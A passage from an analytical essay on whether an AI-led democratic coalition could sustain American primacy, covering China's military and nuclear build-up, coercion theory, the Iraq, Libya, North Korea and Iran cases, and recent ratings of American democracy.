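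In a 2015 study, RAND compared American and Chinese forces in two hypothetical wars, one over Taiwan and one over the Spratly Islands, which are farther from China. It used data for 1996, 2003 and 2010 and a forecast for 2017. China had not caught up overall, but it had narrowed the gap in most areas, especially near Taiwan. Distance helps China because American forces must cross an ocean and operate from a few bases that Chinese missiles can reach.

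### Military spending and nuclear weapons

In 2000 the Pentagon described China's forces as "a sizable but mostly archaic military", according to HSToday. In its latest report, the Pentagon expects China to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, compared with the United States' current 11. The report also lists exercises in which China practised parts of an invasion of Taiwan, including strikes on American forces in the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Yet Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’* (2025) reports that the Pentagon called it "logical" that China's military power should grow with its economy.

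SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks arms and military budgets, estimates that China spent $336 billion on its armed forces in 2025. The United States spent $954 billion, or 2.8 times as much, down from 3.2 times a year earlier and more than twenty times in the early 1990s. Chinese spending has risen for 31 years in a row, starting in 1995, the year of the first missile tests near Taiwan. Between 2016 and 2025 it grew by 62 per cent after inflation, while American spending grew by 11 per cent. Part of the latest narrowing is temporary, since American spending fell in 2025 mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine. Congress has approved over $1 trillion for 2026, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*.

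China does not publish all its military spending, and its soldiers and weapons cost less than American ones. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated China's military spending at $330 billion to $450 billion, when the announced budget was $220 billion, according to Bertuca (2024), in *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B*. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimated that China spent $158 billion on military equipment alone in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). The United States also has to spread its forces around the world, while China can concentrate most of its own in one region.

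The comparison is much better for a coalition. SIPRI's figures for military spending by NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia add up to about $1.7 trillion, more than three times the total for China and Russia. But few European forces could take part in a war in East Asia.

China's nuclear arsenal has grown faster still. The Pentagon estimates that China's warheads numbered in the low 200s in 2020 and the low 600s through 2024, and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives about 620 at the start of 2026. Russia has about 4,400 in its military stockpile and the United States about 3,700, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage, with only about 34 deployed. It added only about 20 in 2025 and would have to add about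 76 a year to pass 1,000 by the end of 2030, so the Pentagon's forecast may be too high. But American forecasters have underestimated China before. Schneider's *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made".

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the size of China's nuclear force has always depended on whom its leaders saw as their main adversary. That adversary is now the United States, which is better able to find and destroy missiles than the Soviet Union was. On this reading, China is trying to ensure that enough warheads would survive an attack. Zhang therefore disagrees with those Americans who see the growth as a sprint towards equality with the United States.

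The New York Times examined more than 100 Chinese studies and found growing concern that AI could help the United States destroy China's missiles, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). The studies don't show that AI can find hidden or mobile launchers today. But a government that fears it might can build more warheads before the coalition gains superiority, which makes the first condition (that a lead in AI yields superiority) harder to meet. The same fear may make China less willing to limit its arsenal. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold talks on nuclear non-proliferation, Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026) reports, but they set no limits.

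### Partners but few allies

China's military build-up is a clear case of internal balancing. China has done much less external balancing, through alliances. Its only formal defence treaty is with North Korea and dates from 1961.

Russia is the closest China has to an ally. It sold China most of the weapons China imported in the 1990s and 2000s, when Western countries refused to supply any after Tiananmen. The two signed a friendship treaty in 2001 that obliges them to consult if either faces a threat, but not to fight for each other. In February 2022 they declared a friendship with "no limits". Since then China has helped Russia withstand Western pressure, at little risk to itself, by buying Russian oil and selling Russia electronics and machine tools that its arms factories need. The two countries' bombers also fly joint patrols. But China has not sent troops to fight Ukraine, as North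 Korea has, and it denies supplying weapons.

China and Russia founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) in 2001 with four Central Asian states. It holds summits and military exercises, and its members share information on groups they call terrorist. India and Pakistan joined in 2017 and fought each other in May 2025. Iran joined in 2023. When Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, the SCO condemned the attack, but India refused to join the statement and no member came to Iran's defence.

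BRICS, named for Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has held summits since 2009 and now also includes Indonesia, Iran, Egypt, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates. It runs a development bank and promotes trade in currencies other than the dollar, but makes no military commitments. The Emirates host American forces, and India works with the United States, Japan and Australia partly because it fears China, whose troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border fight in 2020.

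Both groups are closer to soft balancing than to alliances. Their members want alternatives to Western banks, currencies and sanctions, and few would fight for China. The groups still matter for the second condition (that the coalition's rewards win over third countries), because a government that turns down the coalition's terms is harder to isolate if it can find loans, trade and diplomatic partners elsewhere.

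### How long it takes to overtake a leader

Layne expected uneven growth to end American primacy, and a short calculation shows how long this takes. Suppose the leader's economy is R times as large as the challenger's, and that they grow at steady continuous rates g and h. The ratio shrinks by a factor of e^(h − g) each year, so the challenger draws level when e^((h − g)t) = R. Solving for t gives:

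years to parity = ln(R) / (h − g)

The World Bank puts American output in 1991 at $6.16 trillion and Chinese output at $383 billion, so R, the ratio of the two, was about 16. SIPRI's figures for military spending and its share of output imply that R had fallen to about 1.6 by 2025.

| Yearly gap in growth | Years to parity from 1991 (R = 16) | Years to parity from 2025 (R = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 277 | 47 |
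| 2 points | 139 | 24 |
| 4 points | 69 | 12 |
| 6 points | 46 | 8 |
| 8 points | 35 | 6 |

An American planner in 1991 who expected China's economy to grow four percentage points a year faster than America's would have predicted parity in about 2060, while one who expected a gap of eight points would have predicted it in 2026. Wohlforth's belief that no challenger would emerge for many decades was therefore reasonable if the gap was four points but badly wrong if it was eight.

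Between 1991 and 2021 China's economy grew on average about 8 percentage points a year faster than America's in dollars, and R fell to about 1.3. Several forecasters concluded that China would take the lead around 2028. But from 2021 to 2024 the American economy grew by about 6.5 per cent a year in dollars and the Chinese economy by less than 2 per cent. At those rates China would never catch up.

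China's economy still grew faster in real terms in those three years. But American prices rose quickly, Chinese prices hardly moved, and the yuan lost about a tenth of its value against the dollar. If prices and exchange rates made no further difference, and China grew about two percentage points a year faster than America, close to the recent gap in real growth, its economy would match America's in size in the late 2040s. With a gap of one point, it would not catch up until the 2070s. China's ageing population and weak property market could easily change the gap by a point, as could a technology that sped up one economy more than the other.

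A coalition would stay ahead for longer. The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about 3.3 times as much as China. If China's economy grew two percentage points a year faster than theirs, it would need about 60 years to match them, provided they all stayed in the coalition.

### Whether unipolarity has ended

People disagree about unipolarity largely because they use different measures. The table gives each US figure as a multiple of China's. *Purchasing power* figures adjust for China's lower prices.

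| Measure | United States for every 1 in China |
|---|---|
| Output multiplied by output per head, 2024 | About 10 |
| Nuclear warheads in the military stockpile, 2026 | About 6 |
| Military spending, 2025 | 2.8 |
| Output multiplied by output per head, by purchasing power, 2024 | About 2.4 |
| Output, 2024 | About 1.5 |
| Military equipment spending, 2024 | Just under 1 |
| Output by purchasing power, 2024 | About 0.75 |

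Brooks and Wohlforth deny that primacy is over, and base their case on technology and the ability to use force worldwide. They note that American companies earn more than half of the world's profits in high-technology industries, while Chinese companies earn less than a tenth. They also compare 13 kinds of equipment for projecting power, such as nuclear submarines, heavy transport aircraft and satellites, and find that China has more than a third of the American capability in only two. They accept that the American lead has shrunk since the 1990s, and call the present system "partial" unipolarity.

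Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues that total output makes populous countries look stronger than they are. A large, poor population produces a great deal but consumes most of what it produces, and the government has to feed and police its people before it can spend anything abroad. China, for example, lost the First Opium War to Britain in 1842 despite having the larger economy. Beckley therefore multiplies output by output per head to account for both size and efficiency.

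On that measure, at market prices, the United States is still about ten times as powerful as China, down from more than a thousand times in 1991. At purchasing power parity, which is arguably a better basis for a country that makes most of its own weapons, today's lead falls to between two and three to one. Beckley's measure therefore supports the claim that the United States is ahead, but not that it is as far ahead as it was in 1991.

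Layne declared unipolarity over in a 2012 article, citing China's growing share of world output and American debts after the financial crisis. Øystein Tunsjø, a Norwegian scholar, argues in *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics* (2018) that China's lead over the next country matters as much as how far it trails the United States. China's economy is about four times the size of Germany's, the third largest, so on this view the world has two great powers. Jennifer Lind of Dartmouth College reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by comparing China with past great powers.

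Measures of worldwide power are a poor guide to whether the United States could still coerce China. In March 1996 the United States could send two carrier groups to the waters near Taiwan without much fear of a Chinese attack. A president who sent them today would have to expect that China could find them and might be able to sink them, even though the United States still leads on most of the measures Brooks and Wohlforth prefer.

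## Iraq, Libya and North Korea, weak states facing a superior military

Russia and China had nuclear arsenals that ruled out an American invasion. In the early 1990s Iraq and Libya had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea had at most enough plutonium for one or two. Amodei expects the coalition's adversaries to eventually accept its bargain, partly to "not fight a superior foe", and these three states had strong reason to avoid such a fight. Libya accepted a similar bargain in 2003, and eight years later Western aircraft helped overthrow its ruler. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons and the United States invaded it anyway, while North Korea built a bomb and has not been invaded.

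### Why a weak state might resist

Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, argues in *Unrest Assured* that a world with one great power should produce wars between that power and weak states. He calls the other states that could deter the great power from attacking "major powers", by which he means the nuclear-armed states, and the rest "minor powers".

During the Cold War, a minor power that quarrelled with one superpower could turn to the other. After 1991 it had nobody to turn to, and the United States could attack it without risking war with an equal power. Iraq's Tariq Aziz complained after the Gulf War that his country no longer had a patron. Serbia counted on Russia in 1999, but Russia ended up pressing it to accept NATO's terms.

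Most minor powers therefore do what the leader wants. Monteiro expects resistance mainly from states with a grievance against one of the leader's regional allies, because they gain least from the existing order. Such a state cannot be sure that the leader will leave it alone, and a nuclear weapon would be its surest protection. The leader demands that it stop pursuing one, because a nuclear-armed opponent is almost immune to its threats for good. The weak state will probably lose if it fights, but conceding is certain to leave it defenceless. Monteiro concludes that a preventive war is likely, and that each such war gives the leader's remaining opponents a reason to seek nuclear weapons faster.

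He thinks this can happen even if the leader only defends the status quo. The danger grows if the leader tries to change the status quo in its favour, as he says the United States did in the Middle East after the September 2001 attacks. Complete withdrawal would keep the leader out of wars but allow other states to fight each other.

Monteiro's figures count "great-power years", each of which is one great power in one year.

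| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two superpowers, 1946–89 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| New wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |

The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those years make up less than a tenth of its history but more than a quarter of its time at war.

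The comparison with the Cold War overstates the change, because its average includes the Soviet Union, which spent few of those years in interstate wars. The United States alone fought in Korea or Vietnam in about 13 of the 44 years, or 30 per cent, so its share of years at war roughly doubled after 1989 rather than nearly quadrupling.

Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, objected that Monteiro's measure was a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". By other measures, such as the number of wars or a person's chance of dying in one, he thought unipolarity was the most peaceful system yet, mainly because the great powers were not fighting each other. He added that both wars soon turned into campaigns against insurgents, which accounted for well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990. A theory about relations between states does not obviously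 explain those campaigns. In his view, unipolarity made the wars possible but not necessary, and the United States could learn to avoid them, as it did for a time after Vietnam.

Both men can be right because they measure different things. A world without war between great powers is a huge gain for most people, but it does not reassure a government that the leading power considers an enemy, and the entente strategy needs such governments to accept its terms.

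### Threats and promises

American threats have worked 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts, according to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion by the political scientist Reid Pauly. Stronger states overall got what they demanded in 36 per cent of cases. These rates probably understate the value of power, because a government that expects to give way often does so before anyone threatens it. But the American rate is still low for a country that could hurt almost any of its targets.

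In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) blames what he calls the *assurance dilemma*: the steps that make a threat believable also make the accompanying promise harder to believe. "Disarm or I will attack" works only if the target thinks disarming will prevent the attack.

A government in this position can reason much like one weighing the reward of EU membership. It should comply if (d − c) × H > L, where d is the chance of an attack if it defies the demand, c is the chance of an attack even if it complies, H is the harm an attack would do, and L is what it loses by complying. Suppose H is 10 and L is 3. If d is 0.6 and c is 0.1, the left side is 5, so the government complies. A far stronger opponent might raise d to 0.9 and c to 0.7. The left side then falls to 2, so the government resists even though the threat is more credible.

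Monteiro argues in *Why US Power Does Not Deter Challenges* that the Soviet Union, unlike these weak states, could safely accept American demands because it could retaliate against any attack that followed. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to Pauly's book, argues that this promise mattered more than the secret American offer to remove missiles from Turkey. The United States was the stronger country, but the Soviet Union could punish it for breaking the promise.

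Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested the idea on 1,028 Americans in 2018. (Allan Dafoe also reviewed a draft of *Machines of Loving Grace*.) The participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan controls. The story varied in whether China or the United States was stronger in the region, and in whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

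Chinese superiority made participants more likely to believe the threat, but less likely to believe that China would stop if it got the islands. The first effect was about twice as large as the second, so a stronger China met less resistance overall. A Chinese record of keeping promises made participants about 13 per cent less willing to resist, without making the threat less believable.

The result partly favours the entente strategy, since power helped on balance. But participants initially thought China's threat was about as likely as not to be real, which left plenty of room for extra power to make it more credible. Cebul and colleagues warn that where a threat is already credible, extra power may mostly make the promise less credible. The participants were also ordinary Americans answering a survey, whereas a dictator would be risking his own life.

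### Iraq

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Trade sanctions were to remain until it complied, and American, British and, at first, French aircraft patrolled large parts of the country. This policy of containment deprived Saddam Hussein of the materials for a bomb. Iraq admitted inspectors and destroyed its stocks, but it did much of this secretly and could not prove afterwards what it had destroyed.

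Recordings of Saddam's meetings, which American forces captured in 2003, show why he did not clear the matter up. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, Iraq admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew. Over the decade its leaders concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

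American policy gave Saddam grounds for thinking so. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. In 1998 Congress made it official policy to support his removal. He therefore had little to gain from full disclosure, which could also have given his enemies new evidence against him.

In March 2003, after the dispute at the Security Council, President George W. Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. The invaders toppled his government in three weeks and found no stocks of the weapons of mass destruction they had come for. *Unrest Assured* reports that Saddam had expected France or Russia to prevent the war, and thought that heavy casualties would make the Americans back down. He may have defied the ultimatum partly because he doubted the threat, but by then the United States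 was offering him no terms that would have left him in power.

Containment had at least kept Iraq from rebuilding its weapons, and it did not require Saddam to believe any promise. Chip controls are the part of Amodei's plan most like containment. They can slow a rival whether or not it trusts the coalition, but they cannot make it stop trying.

#### Democracy by force

American leaders had justified the invasion partly by the hope that a democratic Iraq would help spread democracy in the region. The occupation authorities dissolved the army and banned senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs, which left many armed men aggrieved and without an income. Iraqis voted in January 2005 and approved a constitution that October, but by 2006 Sunni and Shia militias were fighting a civil war. The last American combat troops left in 2011. In 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group that grew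 out of the insurgency, captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities, and held it for three years.

Nearly 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the conflict. Iraq has since held regular elections and changed prime ministers peacefully, which was impossible under Saddam. But armed groups, some of them loyal to Iran, have great influence, and Freedom House still rates the country Not Free.

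A study of seventy twentieth-century cases in which foreigners replaced a country's government suggests that the difficulties were predictable. *Forced to Be Free?*, by Monten and Downes, found that sponsoring elections and other democratic reforms was not enough. Democracy took hold mainly in countries that were already economically developed and fairly homogeneous and that had some experience of representative government. Iraq was deeply divided and had lived under dictators for decades.

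According to a Belfer Center brief on this research, weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democracies afterwards. Superior force would therefore help the coalition least with the fourth condition (that democracy gains ground within countries) in the places where such force was easiest to use.

More than 40 per cent of states also have a civil war within ten years of a foreign-imposed regime change, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) finds from two centuries of cases that such changes make civil war more likely and do not make later conflict with the intervening country less likely. Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, add that relations between the two countries worsen more often than they improve. This research gives little support to hopes of spreading democracy by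 conquest, though much of it comes from one scholar and his colleagues, and not all of the harm is the effect of intervention, since foreigners tend to intervene in places that are already unstable.

### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi had bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a black market run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, his envoys approached Britain and the United States. On 19 December, six days after American soldiers captured Saddam, Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

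*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* argues that fear after the invasion of Iraq made Gaddafi readier to explore a deal, but was not enough to close one. He suspected that Britain and the United States meant to disarm him and attack anyway. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, the invasion and Saddam's capture made him ask for more assurances. British and American officials spent months providing them. They kept opponents of a deal away from the talks, and showed the Libyans intelligence from inside Khan's network, so Gaddafi knew that an admission would reveal little new. He also received repeated promises that the United States would not seek to remove him.

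Libya shipped out its nuclear equipment in 2004. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. For some years this was the best evidence that a superior power could persuade a hostile dictator to stop competing.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. As his troops advanced on Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO's air campaign went on until rebels caught and killed Gaddafi that October. Libyans elected a parliament in 2012, but militias kept their weapons, and in 2014 the country split between rival governments. A ceasefire has largely held since 2020. The national election planned for December 2021 never took place, and rival authorities still govern the east and west.

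It is debatable whether the United States broke its word. Pauly says it did, while Cebul and colleagues say only that it arguably did. The officials who made the bargain had not promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, and he was threatening a massacre. It is also unclear whether keeping the programme would have saved him, because Libya was far from having a bomb. But other dictators will mainly notice that Gaddafi disarmed and that the countries he struck the bargain with then helped to overthrow him.

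The same thing could easily happen under Amodei's plan. A coalition that promotes democracy would sooner or later see an uprising against a ruler who had accepted its bargain. It would then have to let him crush the protesters or break its promise to him, which would show every other ruler that its promises were unreliable.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1993 inspectors suspected that it had made more plutonium than it admitted, and it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, but an attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul, the South Korean capital.

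The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, a group led by the United States would build it two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. The group would also deliver 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea or threaten to do so.

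The freeze held for eight years, but neither side did all it had promised. Fuel often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and builders did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly buying enrichment technology from Khan's network. When American officials confronted it that October, the agreement collapsed. The fuel deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it withdrew from the NPT. That April, two weeks after Baghdad fell, it told American diplomats that it already had nuclear weapons. It first tested one on 9 October 2006.

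Monteiro argues that North Korea moved quickly to get a bomb once the United States became more aggressive in late 2001. The order of events only partly supports him. North Korea began buying enrichment technology in the 1990s and left the NPT two months before the invasion of Iraq. Fear of an American attack may have sped up the programme, but it cannot have been the only reason for it.

North Korean officials have nevertheless cited the other two cases to explain why they will not disarm. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, the foreign ministry said that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and then attacked it. In 2016 state media said Saddam and Gaddafi had both met their ends after giving up their nuclear programmes. In 2018, when John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for talks, a senior North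 Korean diplomat angrily rejected the comparison. These statements are partly propaganda, since a government that wants the bomb for other reasons would say the same, but they are hard to rebut because the facts they cite are largely correct.

North Korea has held six nuclear tests, the last and largest in 2017, and has flown missiles with the range to reach the American mainland. In 2025 SIPRI estimated that it had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough fissile material for up to 40 more. In 2022 it passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible. It regained a patron in 2024, when it signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia.

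Nuclear weapons may get too much credit for North Korea's survival, since its threat to Seoul and its treaty with China protected it before its first nuclear test in 2006. But that protection was not enough to make its leaders feel safe, and four American presidents have since negotiated with or tolerated a government they would have preferred to see gone.

### Iran

Iran's record includes both compliance and defiance. In 2003, with American troops next door in Iraq, it cut back its work on a nuclear weapon, although nobody had offered it an assurance. *When Do Threats Work?* argues that fear alone worked here, but only partly, because Iran continued other nuclear work in less visible forms.

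Iran went further in 2015, when it accepted strict limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration had separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iranian missiles and foreign policy, so Iran could expect relief for meeting the nuclear demands alone. Iran agreed just four years after Gaddafi's death, which suggests a bad precedent can be overcome.

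The agreement also left Iran with some centrifuges and all its expertise, so it could start again if the other side cheated. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, until it was enriching uranium close to weapons grade.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before a planned round of talks with the United States, and American aircraft then bombed three nuclear sites. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026, while talks were again under way, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April.

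Iran was keeping to its limits in 2018 when it lost the promised sanctions relief, and it was negotiating when both attacks came. Defenders of the attacks can still say that Iran brought them on itself by enriching so much uranium. It had come close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but did not have one to deter them, which is the stage at which Monteiro expects a preventive war.

### What might make a promise believable

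Libya and Iran both made serious concessions, so weak states do sometimes believe a superior power. In that limited sense, the third condition (that rivals accept the bargain) can be met. But neither bargain survived the next political change in the stronger country or uprising in the weaker one. Only its own judgement of its interests bound the United States to keep its side, and that judgement changed.

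A coalition could apply some of the lessons by tying each benefit to a single demand and by building a record of keeping agreements with smaller countries before asking a large one to trust it. Several democracies would find it harder than one president to abandon an agreement overnight, but they would also have more trouble speaking for one another. Israel, for example, was not a party to the 2015 agreement and remained free to attack.

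A rival protects itself best by making concessions it can reverse, as Iran could when the United States left the 2015 agreement. China would accept that kind of bargain most easily, but it could then resume the AI race. An eternal 1991 seems to require the coalition to insist that China give up that ability for good, which would be the sort of disarmament that Gaddafi accepted and North Korea refused.

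China is also in a far better position than Iraq or Libya were, because it can retaliate. That makes China harder to threaten, but it also makes concessions safer, as they were for the Soviet Union in 1962. If the coalition's AI took away that ability, the threat would become much stronger, and Chinese leaders would have the same reason Saddam had to doubt that compliance would save them.

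## Democracy and restraint in the United States, the leading state

Libya and Iran made bargains with a superior power and were then subject to whatever its leaders decided next. A rival that accepted the entente strategy's offer would be in the same position, so the strategy's fifth condition is that the leading democracies stay democratic and use their superiority wisely. In the early 1990s hardly anyone doubted that they would stay democratic. Even Krauthammer, who thought any early end to American primacy would have domestic causes, did not list a weakening of American democracy among them.

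### American democracy in the ratings

Pew Research Center (2026) compared three international measures of democracy and found that all three showed a notable decline in the United States in 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second presidency, though the size of the decline varied by measure. The table gives scores from V-Dem, Freedom House and Bright Line Watch, a project that surveys hundreds of American political scientists several times a year.

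| Measure | Before | Latest | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy (0–1) | 0.75 in 2024 | 0.57 in 2025 | 24% |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy (0–1) | 0.84 in 2024 | 0.74 in 2025 | 12% |
| V-Dem, checks by Congress (0–1) | 0.86 in 2024 | 0.61 in 2025 | 29% |
| V-Dem, checks by the courts (0–1) | 0.90 in 2024 | 0.84 in 2025 | 7% |
| Freedom House (0–100) | 84 for 2024 | 81 for 2025 | 4% |
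| Bright Line Watch experts (0–100) | 67 in November 2024 | 60 in July 2026 | 10% |

V-Dem's score for the United States fell more than its score for any other country that year, by about three times the next largest fall. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores in V-Dem's records since 1789 followed a bigger one-year drop. The biggest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany occupied it. The United States went from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries, and for the first time in over 50 years, Nord and colleagues do not class it as a liberal democracy.

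The worst damage was to Congress's role as a check on the president. The experts' rating of whether Congress investigates executive misconduct fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. Congress passed 49 laws in 2025, most of them minor, while Trump signed 225 executive orders. He also dismissed the inspectors general, the government's internal auditors, at at least 17 agencies.

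Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still rates the United States as Free, with full marks for the fairness of its national elections and the opposition's chance of winning them. It gives only 2 points out of 4 for whether elected representatives determine policy, partly because the administration withheld money that Congress had approved and spent other money without its approval. The United States lost 3 points in 2025, and Freedom House reports that no other country rated Free lost more, but this is a small loss compared with the 24 per cent fall in V-Dem's index. Part of the gap arises because Freedom House adds up its points, whereas V-Dem partly multiplies the electoral and liberal halves of its index, so a fall in one half also reduces what the other contributes.

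Most of the decline came before Trump's second term, under presidents of both parties. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) puts the American score for 2005 at 93, and nine of the twelve points lost since then went before he returned to office.

Experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch lowered their rating of American democracy to 53 in April 2025, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017, and have since raised it to 60. They had recently given Canada 88 and Poland 63. In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 55 per cent of the experts said that the United States had free and fair elections but only moderate checks on those in power. Another 41 per cent said that elections were unfair and the checks weak, which is close to what Levitsky and Way call competitive authoritarianism. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026)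 describes a survey in which federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors judged the rule of law to be at its lowest level in at least a decade.

### Objections to the ratings

All these scores rest on the judgement of scholars, lawyers and analysts, many of whom dislike the president. Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing* makes this complaint about Bright Line Watch, and notes that its experts' average score fell from 60 at the end of 2025 to 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The raid bears on checks and balances because Trump ordered it without asking Congress, even if a raid abroad does not obviously make a country less democratic at home.

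Partisanship alone does not explain the experts' scores either. In July 2026 Republicans in the general public rated American democracy at 59, almost the same as the experts' 60, while Democrats rated it at 50. But the experts and Republicans had different reasons for their ratings. Only 25 per cent of Republicans thought that elections were free of widespread fraud, compared with 81 per cent of the experts.

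People also disagree about what democracy requires. Trump's supporters argue that voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and that an official he cannot dismiss is not accountable to anyone the public elected. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended legal protection from dismissal for the heads of independent agencies. On this view, V-Dem has counted returning control to the elected president as a loss for democracy. The argument is much weaker for spending, because the Constitution gives that power to Congress, which voters also elect.

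Freedom House has a grievance of its own, since American aid cuts reduced its income. HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* explains that the ratings receive no government money. Freedom House also recorded the mildest decline of the three, which one would not expect if it were retaliating.

V-Dem's wide margin of error puts the 2025 score between 0.51 and 0.62, but even the top of that range is far below 0.75. Its experts assess elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still relied on the 2024 vote. The next real test was therefore the congressional midterms of November 2026.

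### The midterm elections

Bright Line Watch's experts widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the legitimacy of the 2026 midterm results. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Trump told The New York Times that he was "absolutely willing to accept those results" (Hindustan Times, *Trump says he will accept election results*, 2026). Brendan Nyhan, who co-directs Bright Line Watch, said that "the system held" (Langfitt, *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, 2026). The experts had been too pessimistic, as Bright Line Watch had found them to be in earlier forecasts.

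Levitsky told the same reporter that the administration had tried to centralise voter lists, restrict voting by post and redraw electoral districts in its own favour, and that it had failed largely because lawyers sued and courts often blocked it. The White House dismissed the report as ridiculous and said Trump had done more than any other president to secure fair elections.

The Democrats' victory shows that American voters could still remove a governing party from power in Congress, which is the most important part of the fifth condition. It does not prove that the parties competed on equal terms, since Mečiar lost in Slovakia in 1998 and Orbán lost in Hungary in 2026 after each had changed the system in his own favour. From January 2027 Democrats will be able to investigate and issue subpoenas, although Trump keeps his veto.

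Voters were mainly reacting to the cost of living and the war against Iran, which PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job,' blames Republican candidates* (2026) links to high prices. Nyhan saw little sign that they were defending democracy as such. This is mildly encouraging for the entente strategy, because it suggests that an electorate may punish a leader who uses superior force badly. But the election came eight months after the attack on Iran and nineteen months after the experts' rating reached its low point. If the American lead in AI is as short as Amodei estimates, a president could misuse and lose it between national elections.

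### A national strategy without democracy promotion

Every American president from 1991 to 2017 said he wanted to spread democracy, though their efforts were uneven. The National Security Strategy that the Trump administration published in December 2025 abandons that aim. It criticises the foreign policy elites who convinced themselves after the Cold War that "permanent American domination of the entire world" served the country's interests. The quoted phrase is a fair description of an eternal 1991 with one state in charge.

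The strategy says that the United States will seek good relations with other countries without imposing democratic change that differs widely from their traditions. It singles out the Gulf monarchies as governments that Washington should stop lecturing. But it still calls for American superiority. The United States is to keep a military advantage large enough to deter a war over Taiwan, and its technology is to set the world's standards, above all in AI.

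It even contains something like Amodei's bargain. Countries that take on more of their own region's defence and align their export controls with American ones may get better terms on trade, technology and arms. They have to help against rivals but don't have to support democracy. A friendly dictatorship would therefore qualify, which settles for now a question that Amodei left open.

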